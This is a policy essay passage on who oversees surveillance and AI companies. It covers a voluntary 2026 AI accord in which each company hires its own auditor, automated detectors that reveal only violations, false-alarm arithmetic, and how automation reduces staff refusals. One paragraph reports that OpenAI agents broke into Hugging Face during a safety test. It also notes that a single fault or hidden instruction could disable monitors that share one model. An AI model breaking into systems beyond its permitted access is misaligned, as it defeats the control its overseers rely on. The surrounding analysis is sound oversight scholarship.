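On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed an accord under which each company will check its own safety controls and hire an outside auditor. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* says the accord is voluntary, imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year. Letting companies hire their own auditors resembles the old system in Gujarat. The companies' internal safety staff have even less protection. Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) reports that three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work".

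| Structure | Who chooses the overseers? | Who pays? | Who can remove them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety regulator | President chooses the heads, with Senate approval | Companies, through compulsory fees, or taxpayers | President can probably dismiss the heads |
| Public interest group | The group | Members and donors | The group; the government can end access to secrets |
| Licensed private overseers | The companies choose among licensed bodies | Probably the companies | Companies can switch; the government can withdraw a licence |
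| Hassabis's standards body | Not specified | Mostly the industry | Not specified |
| Auditors under the 2026 accord | Each company | Each company | Each company |

### Software that reveals only violations

Automating oversight could make the selection and corruption of staff a smaller problem, because there would be fewer people to choose, pay and remove. Software could scan surveillance data that no person sees and raise an alarm only when it finds something on a defined list. Similarly, a drug-sniffing dog reveals only whether a bag contains illegal drugs, while an officer who opens the bag sees everything in it. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a dog's sniff of luggage is not a search, partly for this reason.

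Nielsen hopes that "provably beneficial surveillance" could prevent catastrophes while protecting liberties at least as well as today's arrangements do. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proof where possible and real-world safeguards elsewhere. He is encouraged that surveillance has been badly designed so far, because this leaves obvious improvements to try, such as dividing the work among people with different motives, which operators rarely do. He cites the messaging app Signal as an example of what happens when the people in charge put users first.

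Apple came close to deploying a system of this kind. In 2021 it announced software that would compare photos being uploaded to its cloud storage with a list of known images of child abuse. Apple would have seen only the matching images, and only once an account had about 30 of them. To stop any one government from adding other pictures to the list, Apple would have included an image only if child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied it. Critics replied that governments could still force Apple to search for something else, such as protest posters. Apple could not settle this dispute through code, because it was about who could change the list. It dropped the plan in December 2022.

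A narrow detector can also pass on its operator's mistakes. In 2011 Lisa Lit and colleagues asked 18 dog handlers to search rooms that contained no drugs or explosives, after telling them there might be some. The handlers reported at least one alert in 123 of 144 searches.

Even impartial software would raise false alarms, and each would expose an innocent person to a human viewer. Suppose Bostrom's software raised an average of one false alarm per person every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. That would be much less intrusive than the Stasi, but with eight billion people to watch, 45,000 officers would still see 800,000 innocent people a day, or about 18 each.

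Software could also check every search that officials make, whereas human reviewers check only a sample. It could compare the searches with staff members' private contacts and report only the matches, so no manager would need to see the contacts themselves. This should make snooping like that at the NSA much riskier for the snooper. But like an access log, it would miss abuses that the agency's head had approved.

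AI monitors may themselves need oversight. According to 李, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code, during a safety test reported in 2026. If every oversight body used the same company's model, one fault or hidden instruction could disable all of them at once. A body that relied on a company's model to inspect that company would also have a conflict of interest.

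### Fewer staff to refuse

The human staff of a surveillance system can snoop, but they can also refuse to take part in abuse. On the night of 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, a Stasi officer in charge of passport control at a Berlin border crossing, faced a growing crowd and had no clear orders. He opened the gate, even though the Stasi had selected its officers for loyalty and he had served for 25 years. Software controlling the gate would have kept it shut until somebody with authority changed its instructions.

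Cutting staff reduces both the chance of employing an unsuitable officer and the chance that someone will refuse or expose an illegal order. If 5% of officers are unsuitable, reducing a team from twenty to three lowers the chance that it includes at least one from 64% to 14%. If each officer also has a 10% chance of refusing or exposing an illegal order, the same cut lowers the chance that anyone will do so from 88% to 27%. Automation therefore protects the public from rogue staff but leaves it more exposed to a rogue head. Refusal was rare at the FBI and the Stasi, so the loss may be smaller than these figures suggest, though one refusal at the right moment can matter a great deal.

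Automation also shifts power to the people who build and update the software. Nielsen himself is "extremely uneasy" that technical solutions transfer power to those who understand the technology. An official who wants to misuse an automated system needs help only from someone who can change it, and few outsiders could detect the change.

Dividing control of the software would help. Suppose five people hold keys, changing the list of violations requires any three of them, and each holder has a 10% chance of being unsuitable. If the key-holders are independent, the chance that at least three are unsuitable is just under 1%, compared with 10% if one person controls the list. But if one president or company appoints all five and can replace any who refuse, they offer little more protection than a single holder.
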